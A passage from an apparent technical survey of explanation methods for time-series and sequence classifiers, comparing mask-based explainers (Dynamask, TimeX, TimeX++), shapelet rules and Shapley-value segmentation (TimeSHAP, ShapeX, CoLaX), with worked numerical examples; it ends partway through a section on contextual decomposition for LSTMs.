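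The main experiments covered a detector of malicious PDF files and a recurrent network that finds where each function starts in a program's bytes. Both classifiers were at least 98.6% accurate. *LEMNA* reports that its surrogate approximated them with about a tenth of LIME's error. When the researchers removed the five highest-ranked features, at most 25% of the inputs kept their original class. LEMNA differs from LIME in the mixture and the penalty, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The five features need not be adjacent, so the removal test is evidence that they matter, but not that LEMNA found the right segment.

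### Rationale networks

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had already built a similar penalty into the model itself. Their system consists of two networks. The generator reads a whole review and selects some of its words, with zₜ = 1 for a selected word and 0 for any other. The predictor, which they call the encoder, receives only the selected words, known as the rationale, and predicts the reviewer's rating y. Training minimises the expected value of

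‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

A review of 145 words has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, far too many to average over. Training therefore samples a few from the generator, computes the loss for each, and makes those with lower loss more likely.

The experiment used beer reviews that averaged 145 words and gave separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 of them, annotators had marked which aspect each sentence described. Of the words the generator selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance, and the equivalent figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. An attention model that selected about as many words reached 81%, 88% and 65%. The measure counts any word from the right sentence as correct, so it is a weak test of whether the selected phrases start and end in the right places.

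A rationale explains the new pair of networks, not a classifier already in use. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a post-hoc variant, which trains a predictor on complete reviews, freezes it, and then trains a generator to select the words that most raise the predictor's output for a class. The same two penalties apply. However, the frozen predictor now has to score fragments, although it was trained only on complete reviews.

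### Dynamask: one mask for one input

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced, also leaves the original model unchanged but trains no generator. It optimises a new mask for each input, with a weight mₜᵢ for variable i at step t. As the weight falls, the reading fades into μₜᵢ, the average of the same variable over nearby steps:

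x̃ₜᵢ = mₜᵢ xₜᵢ + (1 − mₜᵢ) μₜᵢ

The mask M minimises

E(M) + λₐ ‖sort(M) − rₐ‖² + λ_c Σ |mₜ₊₁,ᵢ − mₜᵢ|

The middle term sorts the weights and compares them with rₐ, a list of zeros followed by ones, where a is the fraction of ones. With a = 0.1, the term pulls the highest tenth of the weights towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The user can fix a or let Dynamask search for the smallest value that keeps the error below a threshold.

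For their main test, Crabbé and van der Schaar reused the two-state simulation from the work on FIT, but counted a variable as important at every step where it determined the label, not only when the state switched. Dynamask reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for integrated gradients and at most 0.70 for the other methods. Dynamask marked 32% of the readings as important, close to the true share of one third, while integrated gradients marked 87%.

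Another of their results exaggerates Dynamask's advantage. They used a simple function whose output depended only on a few known time steps, and measured the area under the recall curve, which is the share of important readings found, averaged over all thresholds. Dynamask scored 0.68 and occlusion 0.14. But occlusion gives every irrelevant reading in this function a score of exactly 0, so it separates important from irrelevant readings almost perfectly. Its recall is low because its scores for the important readings vary widely and many fall below the higher thresholds, whereas Dynamask pushes all of those scores towards 1.

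### TimeX and TimeX++

Optimising a mask for every input is slow if a hospital has thousands of recordings. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, instead trained a network, TimeX, to produce masks. For each step, it outputs the probability pₜ of keeping that step. With one variable and T steps, the penalties on the mask are

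L_M = Σ [pₜ log(pₜ/r) + (1 − pₜ) log((1 − pₜ)/(1 − r))] + (λ/T) Σ |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The first sum is lowest when every pₜ equals r, which the user chooses. With r = 0.1, a step's term in this sum is 2.30 if the step is certain to be kept and 0.11 if it is certain to be dropped. The second sum is the connection penalty. In TimeX's formula, each difference appears as the square root of its square, which is its absolute value.

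TimeX turns the probabilities into zeros and ones before applying the mask, because partial weights can leave a pattern intact. Suppose a model checks whether reading A is larger than reading B, with A = 10 and B = 4. Weights of 0.5 for A and 1 for B turn the readings into 5 and 4. A is still larger, so the prediction doesn't change, although the mask gives B the higher importance.

Masked recordings look unlike the training data, so Queen and colleagues do not run the original network on them. They copy it and train the copy on masked inputs to match the original in two ways. The predictions should agree, and so should the distances between inputs in the networks' internal representations. If zᵢ represents recording i in the original network and zᵢᴱ represents its masked version in the copy, training reduces

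(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ [D(zᵢ, zⱼ) − Dᴱ(zᵢᴱ, zⱼᴱ)]²

where D and Dᴱ measure how close two representations are, and N is the number of recordings in a training batch.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, object that a copy can behave like the original without relying on the same parts of the input. Copying also requires access to the original's weights. The mask can also encode the answer instead of showing the evidence for it, a problem called signalling. For example, if the explainer keeps a long run for one class and a short one for the other, the copy could learn to recognise the class from the length alone.

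TimeX++ starts from the information bottleneck, a principle that looks for a reduced input X′ that retains little information about the full input X but still predicts the output Y:

minimise I(X; X′) − α I(X′; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Because this quantity is hard to estimate for long series and the objective permits signalling, Liu and colleagues replace both terms. A small network generates a complete series X̃ from the input and its mask, and the frozen original network classifies X̃. Training minimises

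L_LC + α L_M + β(L_KL + L_dr)

The label term L_LC compares the original network's predictions for X and X̃. L_M contains the penalties on the mask, including the connection penalty. L_KL keeps the generated series close to the distribution of the real data, and L_dr keeps X̃ close to a version of the input with random noise in the dropped steps.

Liu and colleagues set r = 0.5 throughout, so the term meant to keep the mask compact does not favour a short mask on its own. At that value, the penalty for keeping a step with certainty is 0.69, the same as for dropping it with certainty.

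Liu and colleagues counted the QRS complexes in electrocardiograms as the correct segments, because a classifier can detect arrhythmias there. They also retrained TimeX++ without the connection penalty.

| Method | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.660 |
| TimeX++ without the connection penalty | 0.607 |
| TimeX | 0.472 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.328 |
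| WinIT | 0.305 |

Removing the penalty lowered the score from 0.660 to 0.607, which is direct evidence that it helps. But even without the penalty, TimeX++ did much better than TimeX, which has it, so most of the improvement came from other changes. Removing L_dr lowered the score to 0.152. The test favours connected masks, because a QRS complex is an unbroken run, and it assumes that the network relies on the complexes rather than on something else, such as the time between them.

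Dynamask did worse than integrated gradients here, and the gap was larger on LowVar, a synthetic data set where a stretch of low variance determines the class. Dynamask scored 0.139 and integrated gradients 0.869. Fading may be part of the reason, because a nearly flat stretch is already close to its own moving average, so replacing it with that average changes almost nothing.

### Rules about shapelets

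A mask can only highlight what a recording contains, but a classifier may also respond to something that is missing. In atrial fibrillation, for example, the small wave that normally comes before the QRS complex is absent. LASTS, a method from Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, produces rules about shapelets that must or must not occur:

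1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a series into a few numbers and reconstructs it, generates similar series from slightly altered numbers.
2. The original classifier assigns a class to each of these series.
3. LASTS records which shapelets each series contains. An alternative version uses SAX, which converts a series into letters, and looks for short strings.
4. A decision tree learns to predict the classifier's answers from the shapelets, and the path for the original recording becomes the rule.

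A rule from LASTS might be that the classifier reports a fault if the recording contains a wide spike and lacks the small wave before it. A counterfactual rule gives conditions under which the classifier would choose a different class. LASTS also returns a saliency map and similar series, some that the classifier puts in the same class and some that it puts in a different one.

Spinnato and colleagues object to explainers that cut a series into segments before scoring them, because the cuts are arbitrary. The saliency map in their method, LASTS, needs no such cuts. Its rules still depend on which shapelets are chosen beforehand, since its tree can only combine those. Unlike the mask methods, LASTS does not penalise differences between neighbouring steps, so each segment in a rule takes its length from a shapelet. In a comparison with existing explainers on 15 data sets, they found its explanations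 faithful and stable.

### When the penalty chooses the segment

The penalty on differences allows any length, but its weight makes some lengths far more likely than others. Suppose dropping a run of L steps would raise the error by e. With the objective at the start of this section, the mask keeps the run only if

e > λ₁L + 2λ₂

Lei and colleagues chose λ₁ to make the rationales neither too long nor too short, and set λ₂ = 2λ₁. The penalty is then 5λ₁ for an isolated word and 1.4λ₁ per word in a run of ten. With λ₁ = 0.0003, one of their settings, a single word has to lower the squared error by 0.0015 to offset its penalty. If the prediction is otherwise exact, this corresponds to about 0.2 stars on the five-star scale, so a decisive word would usually be kept. If λ₂ were ten times larger, the threshold would be about 0.55 stars, and more single words would be dropped.

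In a regression such as LEMNA's, the penalty can smooth a short segment away even when its coefficients are large. As a simplified case, take coefficients b that are 1 inside a segment and 0 over a long stretch on either side, and replace them with the β that minimises

½ Σ (βₜ − bₜ)² + λ Σ |βₜ₊₁ − βₜ|

The height of a segment of w steps falls by 2λ/w. With λ = 1, a 20-step segment falls from 1 to 0.9, but a two-step segment falls from 1 to 0. If a heartbeat's decisive feature lasts two readings, it disappears from the explanation however strongly the network depends on it.

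The penalty can also merge neighbouring segments. Filling a gap of g steps adds λ₁g to the penalty but removes 2λ₂, because two boundaries disappear. With Lei and colleagues' weights, filling a gap of up to three words lowers the total loss, provided that the extra words do not make the prediction worse. When the mask's area is fixed, merging can also push out important steps. Suppose two important segments of five steps lie three steps apart, and Dynamask is set to keep ten steps. One run of ten has fewer boundaries than two runs of five, but it includes the three irrelevant steps and leaves out three important ones.

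TimeX's connection penalty also depends on the length of the recording, because the formula divides it by T. The penalty for one segment inside a series is 0.04λ if the series has 50 steps and 0.0004λ if it has 5,000. A weight tuned on short recordings may therefore have very little effect on long ones.

Crabbé and van der Schaar treat the penalty as optional, for users who expect or prefer smooth importance. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) explains that the original rationale penalties were meant to make the selected text intelligible to people. Neither reason implies that the network relies on unbroken runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their objective needs several settings, especially across different data sets, though they report good results with little tuning. Repeating the optimisation with λ₂ halved and doubled is a practical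 check, because a segment that keeps its boundaries is less likely to be a product of the penalty.

Recent methods have mostly changed what the mask selects or how the explainer represents the data. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking as the dominant approach for time series and learns masks over time and frequency together. This could help when a model responds to a rhythm, which occupies a narrow band of frequencies but isn't confined to a short segment of time. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends TimeX++ to produce counterfactual explanations as well as attributions. ShapeX (2025) divides the series into segments first, so it doesn't need to group single steps afterwards.

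### A surrogate can describe the data

A surrogate may predict a network's outputs perfectly and still misidentify the segments that determine them. Suppose that, in a set of heartbeat recordings, every wide QRS complex comes with an inverted T wave, the slower wave that follows it, and that the network uses only the QRS complex. A decision tree that uses only the T wave would match the network's output on every recording, and LASTS could then produce a rule about a segment that has no effect on the network's output.

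Realistic neighbours do not solve this problem and may make it worse. An autoencoder trained on these recordings will tend to generate the two features together, so the tree receives few, if any, examples that would distinguish them. Less realistic copies, such as those LIME uses, can separate the features, but the network's response to those copies may be unreliable.

TimeX has a similar weakness, since its copy can learn to use the T wave during training on masked inputs. Matching the original's internal distances rules out some copies, but it doesn't help if both features produce the same distances. TimeX++ uses the original network in training, which avoids the problem of a copy that relies on different features. But its generator also learns to produce realistic series, and it could restore a wide QRS complex from an inverted T wave that the mask has kept. The original network would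 then give the right answer even though the mask had removed the segment it uses.

*TimeSAE* (2026) reports more faithful explanations than TimeX and TimeX++, including on data that differ from the training set. Such data can expose a surrogate that relies on a coincidence in the original recordings, but only if the coincidence does not hold in the new ones. In the heartbeat example, a more direct test is to edit one recording so that the QRS complex is wide and the T wave is normal, then run the original network on it.

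## Cutting the sequence into segments and dividing credit among them

A segment that a surrogate relies on may have no effect on the original network, so scoring segments by running the original is safer. Running it on every segment of a long recording would take hours, so a common shortcut is to first cut the input into N segments, then treat each segment as one player and compute its Shapley value.

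The second stage can only score the segments that the first produces, so a bad cut leads to a bad explanation no matter how precise the Shapley values are.

### From 2ᴺ runs to a few thousand

A coalition is a set of segments that are present together. The score of segment i is

φᵢ = Σ |C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N! × [F(x[C and i]) − F(x[C])]

The sum runs over every coalition C of the other segments. The factor before the bracket is the share of random orders in which exactly the segments in C come before i. Computing the scores exactly requires the model's output for every coalition, which takes 2ᴺ runs. At a millisecond per run, ten segments take about a second and fifty take more than 35,000 years.

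Sampling makes larger numbers of segments practical. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) describes the usual procedure: draw random orders of the players, add the players one at a time, and average the change each one causes. With 50 segments, 100 orders take 4,902 runs, because the empty and the full input are the same in every order. The changes within each order always add up to the total change in the output, so completeness holds even after one order and is not evidence that the estimates are accurate. Suppose a segment raises the output by 1 in 2% of all orders and otherwise has no effect. Its Shapley value is 0.02, but the standard error after 100 orders is 0.014. Halving that error takes 400 orders.

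KernelSHAP, another common estimator, runs the model on random coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The weights are chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

A third way to save runs is to restrict the coalitions, for example by testing each segment only in combination with its neighbours. With three neighbours, each segment requires at most 16 runs, whatever the length of the recording. The restriction can give wrong scores when distant segments interact. When either of two abnormal heartbeats is enough for a diagnosis, their Shapley values are ½ each. But if they lie at opposite ends of a recording, neither is ever included in the other's coalitions, so both score 1. If the diagnosis instead requires both beats, each scores 0, although removing either one would cancel the diagnosis.

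Series with several variables need more players. Ten time segments and 20 variables give 200 players if each variable is a separate player in each segment. *GroupSegment-SHAP* therefore groups the variables as well as the time steps, so that a player might be blood pressure and heart rate between noon and two o'clock. With four groups of variables, the same series has 40 players.

### Equal lengths and change points

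Equally spaced cuts need no computation, but they are placed without regard to where events begin and end. If an event lasts L steps and the cuts are w steps apart, with w at least as large as L, the chance that a cut falls inside the event is (L − 1)/w. For a QRS complex of 50 readings, the chance is 49% with segments of 100 readings and 10% with segments of 500. The longer segments split fewer events, but a high score then also covers 450 readings outside the complex.

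Change-point methods place the cuts where the series changes. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) describe seven in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. The version of binary segmentation they used adds up how far each reading is from its segment's median, and makes the cut that lowers this total most. For the readings 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, the total is 12 without a cut and 0 with a cut in the middle. The method then repeats the search within each part until it has enough segments. ClaSP trains a classifier at each possible cut to distinguish what comes before from what comes after, and cuts where the classifier does best.

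SeqSHAP, an explainer for sequences of events, cuts a sequence where the distribution of events changes. In the history of a bank account, for example, it might cut between months of small purchases and a sudden series of large transfers. It then treats each segment as one player when dividing credit.

*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) adapts LIME to time series and needs segments for the same reason. Its cutting rule, NNSegment, divides the series into short windows, finds the most similar other window for each, and marks a change point where adjacent windows have different matches. LIMESegment then alters the segments in many copies of the series and fits a local surrogate to the classifier's outputs, so its scores are not Shapley values. Sivill and Flach report better results than existing adaptations of LIME on various classification tasks.

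None of these rules uses the network they are meant to help explain. A recording may change most when the patient stands up, while the classifier may rely on one small wave in an otherwise steady rhythm. A change-point method would then isolate the movement and leave the wave in the middle of a long segment.

### What a misplaced cut does to the scores

Suppose a QRS complex of 50 readings adds 1 to a classifier's output if at least 35 of them are intact, and nothing otherwise. A T wave elsewhere in the recording adds 0.6 and has its own segment.

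| Position of the cut | Scores of the pieces of the complex | Score of the T wave | Segment ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the complex | 1 | 0.6 | The whole complex |
| After 25 readings | ½ and ½ | 0.6 | The T wave |
| After 40 readings | 1 and 0 | 0.6 | The first 40 readings of the complex |

The cut in the middle ranks the less important wave first, although the Shapley values are exact and still add up to 1.6. The cut after 40 readings distorts the ranking less, but it makes the last ten readings look irrelevant.

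The scores would also be ½ and ½ if 20 intact readings were enough. As with the smoke alarms and the bank box, the average alone does not show whether the classifier needs both halves or only one.

A missing cut causes a different error. If a segment contains one pattern that raises the output by 0.5 and another that lowers it by 0.5, its score is 0, and neither pattern appears in the explanation.

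When the segments are equal in length, a simple check for split events is to move all the cuts by half a segment and compute the scores again, which doubles the computation. An event no longer than half a segment can't be split both times. If its two pieces score ½ each in one calculation and the whole event scores 1 in the other, the cut caused the lower scores.

### TimeSHAP: one lump of old events

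Fraud detectors often process hundreds of transactions, but the latest ones tend to matter most. TimeSHAP, an adaptation of KernelSHAP for recurrent networks, therefore uses most of its computation on recent events. It first moves a cut backwards from the end of the sequence. At each position, it treats the events before the cut as one player and those after it as another, so it needs only four coalitions to compute their exact Shapley values. Once the older part's score is within a set tolerance of zero, TimeSHAP treats that part as one unit and scores each later event separately.

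On a network that detects bank account takeovers, this pruning reduced the sequences to about 10% of their length. The latest event carried 41% of the score on average. For a history of 200 events, pruning to 10% leaves 20 recent events and the lump of older events, or 21 players. This reduces the number of possible coalitions from about 10⁶⁰ to about two million, which is still so many that TimeSHAP samples them.

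Scoring the older part of the sequence as a single unit can hide influential events whose effects cancel. Suppose a login from a new country a month ago raised the risk by 0.3, and a successful identity check a day later lowered it by 0.3. The older part scores 0 as a whole, so neither event shows up in the result, though an investigator might well want to know about both.

TimeSHAP also gives little help in finding an influential segment. It groups only the events that together have almost no influence, and it scores the recent events separately. If an account takeover consists of a password reset, a new payee and a transfer, it lists three scores without measuring their joint effect.

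### Eight ways of cutting compared

Papadeas and colleagues tested whether sophisticated segmentation is worth the effort by comparing equal-length segments with those from the seven change-point methods. They used sampled Shapley values, four kinds of classifier and five data sets. The series ranged in length from 150 readings of a hand's position to 4,767 measurements of a star's brightness. Only one of the classifiers, ResNet, was a deep network.

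The researchers used two tests. InterpretTime replaces growing shares of the highest-scoring steps with other values, such as noise or an average, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. AUC Difference replaces the highest-scoring steps with values from the average series of another class, then starts from that average and restores the original steps in the same order. If the scores are good, the probability falls quickly in the first half and recovers quickly in the second.

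For most combinations of classifier and data, the segmentation method made almost no difference, partly because the change-point methods often produced segments of similar lengths. Papadeas and colleagues therefore recommend equal-length segments, which did as well as the other methods or better and took no extra computation. The result shows only that these methods rarely found boundaries that improved the scores, so better boundaries might still help.

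The star data were an exception. Three methods, including binary segmentation, cut those series into a mixture of very long and very short segments. With ResNet as the classifier and zeros as the baseline, the same explanations ranked differently depending on how InterpretTime removed steps. The three methods did worse than the others when it replaced steps with noise drawn from the whole data set, and better when it used the overall mean.

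Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the cutting method. Their comparisons do not test this directly, because they vary the cutting method, the baseline and the replacement values but not the number of segments. The conclusion is plausible, since more segments allow finer boundaries but also require more samples. Users would still need to try several segment counts on their own data.

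The choice of baseline mattered in a few cases. For MiniRocket, a classifier based on thousands of fixed filters, the average training series scored better than zeros under AUC Difference on two data sets. On one of these, the hand positions, zeros scored better under InterpretTime. Papadeas and colleagues looked into the disagreement and found that the classifier's accuracy fell a little and then rose again as InterpretTime corrupted more of the series. The test relies on accuracy falling towards chance. It was originally meant for networks trained with added noise, but the researchers left out that step because it made some of their classifiers less accurate.

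### Dividing a segment's score by its length

Both tests rank individual time steps, so the researchers had to convert each segment's score into scores for its steps. One option is to copy the score to every step. Another is to divide it by the number of steps:

φₜ = φ_S / |S|

where φ_S is the score of segment S and |S| is its length. The table applies both to a long segment and a short one.

| Segment | Score | Copied to each step | Total when copied | Divided among the steps | Total when divided |
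|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 24 | 0.015 | 0.6 |
| 5 steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Copying a segment's score to each of its steps can turn a contribution of 0.6 into a total of 24, so the step scores no longer add up to the change in the output, whereas dividing the score among the steps preserves the total. In the experiments, dividing improved the results in the vast majority of cases, especially for methods that produced uneven segments. It made almost no difference when the segments were equal in length, because it divides every score by about the same number.

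The division also reverses the ranking in the example. The 40-step segment contributes three times as much as the short one, but each of its steps scores less than half as much. Dividing suits a test that removes a fixed share of the steps, because a method does best on that test by choosing the steps with the largest effect per step. The improvement therefore comes partly from the test. The undivided scores of 0.6 and 0.2 show which segment had the most influence.

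Dividing a segment's score equally among its readings also doesn't show which readings mattered. If a single spike accounts for the whole 0.6, it receives 0.015, the same as each of the 39 flat readings around it.

### ShapeX: cutting around learned shapelets

Change-point methods look for changes in one series. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, instead learn from many labelled series which short patterns distinguish the classes, and cut around those patterns. LASTS also explains classifiers through shapelets, but its rules come from a decision tree, while ShapeX runs the original classifier to score each segment. It works as follows:

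1. Learn N shapelets, each a list of L values. A convolution measures how similar each shapelet is to the readings around every time step.
2. Convert the similarities at each step into activations Aₜₙ, which are positive and add up to 1 over the shapelets.
3. For a new series, mark all the steps where a shapelet's activation exceeds a threshold Ω. These steps form the segment for that shapelet.
4. To remove a segment, replace it with a straight line between the readings at its two ends.
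5. Compute the segments' Shapley values from restricted coalitions, using only segments with a direct or indirect connection in time to the one being scored.
6. Divide the absolute value of each score by the segment's length to obtain step scores.

Training minimises

L_cls + λ₁ L_match + λ₂ L_div

The first term rewards activations that predict the correct class. The second penalises the distance between each shapelet and the stretch of the series where its activation peaks, which keeps the shapelets close to patterns that occur in the data. The third is meant to prevent near-copies by penalising pairs of similar shapelets. The printed formula, max(0, δ − similarity), would penalise dissimilar pairs instead, so it probably contains a misprint.

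Each activation measures how similar a shapelet is to the sequence relative to the other shapelets, so a high value need not mean a good match. Suppose two shapelets have similarities of 0.2 and −3 at some step. Their activations are then 0.96 and 0.04, although neither shapelet matches well. A threshold on the activations may therefore mark a stretch that matches one shapelet poorly and the others even worse.

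A shapelet's segment can also consist of several separate runs. If a recording contains twelve wide QRS complexes that match the same shapelet, the formula treats them all as one player. This can help because removing them together reveals their joint effect, which removing one at a time would miss. But the score then applies to a kind of pattern and doesn't show where in the recording that pattern mattered.

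Replacing a removed segment with a straight line between the readings at its two ends avoids the sudden jumps that zeros can create there. But if the segment is itself a steady rise, say from 2 to 6, the line is identical to it. Removing that segment alone then leaves the input unchanged, even if the classifier relies on the rise.

Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on synthetic series of 800 steps with inserted patterns. The class depended on the number of patterns in some data sets and on their type in others. The patterns were either as tall as the surrounding wave or taller. The researchers also tested ShapeX on electrocardiograms, with the QRS complexes as the correct segments. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve with a transformer as the classifier. The last row uses the shapelet activations directly as scores, without segments or Shapley values.

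| Method | Number of patterns, same height | Number of patterns, taller | Type of pattern, same height | Electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.363 | 0.436 | 0.147 | 0.418 |
| TimeX++ | 0.368 | 0.639 | 0.242 | 0.660 |
| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.610 | 0.723 |
| ShapeX activations alone | 0.610 | 0.703 | 0.579 | 0.698 |

ShapeX did best on all four data sets, and its advantage was largest where the patterns were no taller than the wave around them. Huang and colleagues suggest that TimeX++ may have picked out unusually high readings in the other data sets. ShapeX's score on electrocardiograms fell sharply, to 0.472, when the shapelets came from ShapeFormer, an existing classifier, but only slightly, to 0.709, when zeros replaced the straight line.

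The last row weakens the case for ShapeX as an explanation of a particular network. The activations come from training on the correct classes and are computed without the network, yet they reached 0.698 on electrocardiograms, almost as high as the full method's score. Most of the measured success therefore came from finding the patterns that distinguish the classes in the data. The segments did make the results more complete, raising the area under the recall curve from 0.385 to 0.696.

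ShapeX also scored almost the same on electrocardiograms when explaining the transformer (0.723), a convolutional network (0.720) and an LSTM (0.721). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that its explanations are robust. The similar scores could equally mean that the segments hardly depend on the network. If all three networks use the known patterns, a test against those patterns can't distinguish the two possibilities.

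In an occlusion test on 112 data sets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series, Huang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring steps first and measured how well the classifier still performed. ShapeX had the highest average at every share of removed steps, though no method was best on every data set. The test measures whether the remaining steps are sufficient for the classifier. It also suits methods that score whole segments, because they leave complete patterns in place, while a jagged score map leaves fragments that may be unlike anything in the training data.

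On two UCR data sets, replacing the learned segments with segments of equal length gave clearly worse results. This does not contradict Papadeas and colleagues' comparison, where equal lengths did well against alternatives that ignored the class labels. Labels help locate patterns that matter for the classes, but using them requires a separate training stage. The user also has to set the number of shapelets, their length and the threshold. Once trained, ShapeX took 129 seconds on the first synthetic data set, compared with 13 for TimeX++, 50 for integrated gradients and 837 for Dynamask.

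### Does ShapeX find causes?

Huang and colleagues claim that ShapeX reveals causal relationships and not only correlations. The argument treats keeping or removing a segment as an intervention. Let Y(1, C) be the classifier's output when segment n is present along with coalition C, and let Y(0, C) be the output when only C is present. They define the causal effect of the segment as

τₙ = mean over C of [Y(1, C) − Y(0, C)]

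and prove that it equals the segment's Shapley value.

The proof is correct but establishes little, because the two quantities have the same formula once the definitions of Y are substituted. It would work equally well for segments of equal length or with random boundaries, so it gives no reason to believe that shapelets mark causes better than other segments do.

The paper is also unclear about which conditions its proof needs. One stated assumption is that a segment's effect does not depend on whether other segments are present. This fails for the security model that raises an alert only after three events, where the password reset has an effect of 1 if the other two events are present and 0 otherwise. If the assumption held, removing each segment once would give the same scores as averaging over coalitions. The paper then restates the assumption in a weaker form, that the output depends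 only on which segments are present. The formula requires only this weaker form, which holds for any deterministic model.

Restricting the coalitions creates a further gap. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over the restricted coalitions gives only a "shapelet-local" effect, which approximates the effect over all coalitions. The approximation can be poor, as it was for the two distant heartbeats.

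In one case study, a classifier judges whether a finger bone is mature from its outline in an X-ray. ShapeX highlighted steps 40 to 60, which correspond to the growth plate, while TimeX++ highlighted scattered peaks. The growth plate does determine maturity in a child's hand. But a classifier could reach the right answer from the bone's overall shape, in which case the highlighted region would be medically correct but would not explain the classifier's decision.

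ShapeX can support a narrower causal claim. If replacing a segment with a straight line changes the output, the replacement caused the change in that model. Ordinary occlusion supports the same claim, with the same doubts about whether the altered recording is realistic.

### CoLaX: segments that depend on the whole sequence

ShapeX uses the same threshold for a pattern wherever it occurs. CoLaX, which multiplies each match by weights that depend on the whole sequence, changes which patterns become players. If Aₜₖ is the activation of pattern k at step t, the adjusted activation is

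wₖ Aₜₖ (1 + α cₜ)

The weight wₖ measures how relevant the pattern is in this series. The signal cₜ varies over time and is high where the series closely resembles one of the typical contexts learned in training, and α scales its effect. Suppose a spike has an activation of 0.6, with α = 1 and cₜ = 0.5. A weight of 0.9 in a recording made at rest gives 0.81, while a weight of 0.2 in one made during exercise gives 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the spike is a player only in the first recording.

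Zhang and colleagues used the synthetic data sets from the tests of ShapeX. Where the number of patterns determined the class, CoLaX reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.933 with patterns of the same height and 0.977 with taller ones, compared with 0.641 and 0.811 for ShapeX. CoLaX averaged 0.888 over all four data sets. These data only partly fit the idea of context. When the class depends on the number of patterns, the effect of adding one depends on how many others the series contains, but a rule based on the type of pattern has no such obvious dependence.

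To test whether context was responsible, Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights with a fixed set that was the same for every series. The average fell from 0.888 to 0.637, slightly below ShapeX's 0.685. Because the fixed weights were still learned, this drop is good evidence that adapting them to each series helps. It is harder to explain why CoLaX still scored 0.888 on the first data set, close to the full version's 0.933, when random patterns replaced the learned ones. The learned patterns apparently contributed little there.

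On electrocardiograms the improvement was small, from 0.723 to 0.741, but ShapeX had higher average precision over all thresholds (0.840, against 0.765 for CoLaX) and higher average recall (0.696 against 0.674). In a test with two variables and four classes, CoLaX scored 0.535 and a version of ShapeX scored 0.488.

Context affects which segments CoLaX chooses as players but not their Shapley values, so it does not bias the scores of the segments that CoLaX tests. However, CoLaX never tests a pattern with a low weight, even if the classifier relies on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the explanations as correlational rather than strictly causal.

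The raw scores can indicate such omissions. CoLaX leaves everything outside the candidate segments unchanged, so the scores add up to the fall in the output when all the candidates are replaced. If the output falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, the classifier's main evidence may lie outside the candidates. Readers can't see this in the final map, because CoLaX divides all the scores by the largest one. The top segment therefore gets a score of about 1 whether it moved the output by 0.9 or by 0.01.

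## Decomposing an LSTM's hidden state for a chosen phrase

Occlusion and Shapley values measure a segment's influence by changing the input, so their results depend on what replaces the missing part. Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch and colleagues developed for LSTMs, instead runs the network on the complete, unchanged text and splits the hidden state at every step into a part that comes from the chosen phrase alone and a remainder. CD then computes the phrase's score from the phrase's part of the final state.

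### Splitting the state

For a phrase from step q to step r, CD writes both states of the LSTM as sums:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

The β parts contain contributions from the phrase alone. The γ parts contain everything else, including effects that the phrase has jointly with other words. All of them start at zero. A classifier multiplies the last hidden state by a weight matrix W to score the classes, so

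W hₙ = W βₙ + W γₙ

and the phrase's score is W βₙ. It can be read like a coefficient in a logistic regression. For example, if a phrase scores 0.7 higher for "positive" than for "negative", it roughly doubles the odds of a positive review.

The gates make the split difficult. Each gate applies a curved function to a sum of terms, and the function of a sum is not the sum of the functions. CD therefore adds the terms one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages over all orders. With two terms inside a tanh, the first one's share is

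L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

This is the Shapley value of y₁ when the two terms are the players. A gate has at most four terms: the current word, the phrase's part of the previous state, the rest of that state, and a constant called the bias. Four terms can be ordered in only 24 ways. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the bias first, which leaves six orderings.

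The LSTM then multiplies gates by contents. When each factor is written as a sum, expanding the product gives one cross-term for every pair of parts. CD puts a cross-term in β if one part comes from the phrase and the other from the phrase or a bias. All other cross-terms go to γ, including the product of two biases. CD does not split the output gate, because doing so did not improve the results.

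### One step with numbers

Suppose an LSTM whose cell has a single entry reads "not good", and the chosen phrase is "good". Everything the network stored after "not" then counts as outside the phrase. In the candidate content, let "good" add 1 and the earlier state add −2, with no bias. The candidate is tanh(−1) = −0.762, and the share of "good" is

½ [tanh(1) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(−1) − tanh(−2)] = 0.482

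That leaves −1.244 for "not". Suppose the same procedure splits an input gate of 0.8 into 0.5 from the bias, 0.2 from "good" and 0.1 from "not". The table shows the six cross-terms and where each one is assigned.

| Part of the input gate | Times 0.482 from "good" | Times −1.244 from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from the bias | 0.241 (β) | −0.622 (γ) |
| 0.2 from "good" | 0.096 (β) | −0.249 (γ) |
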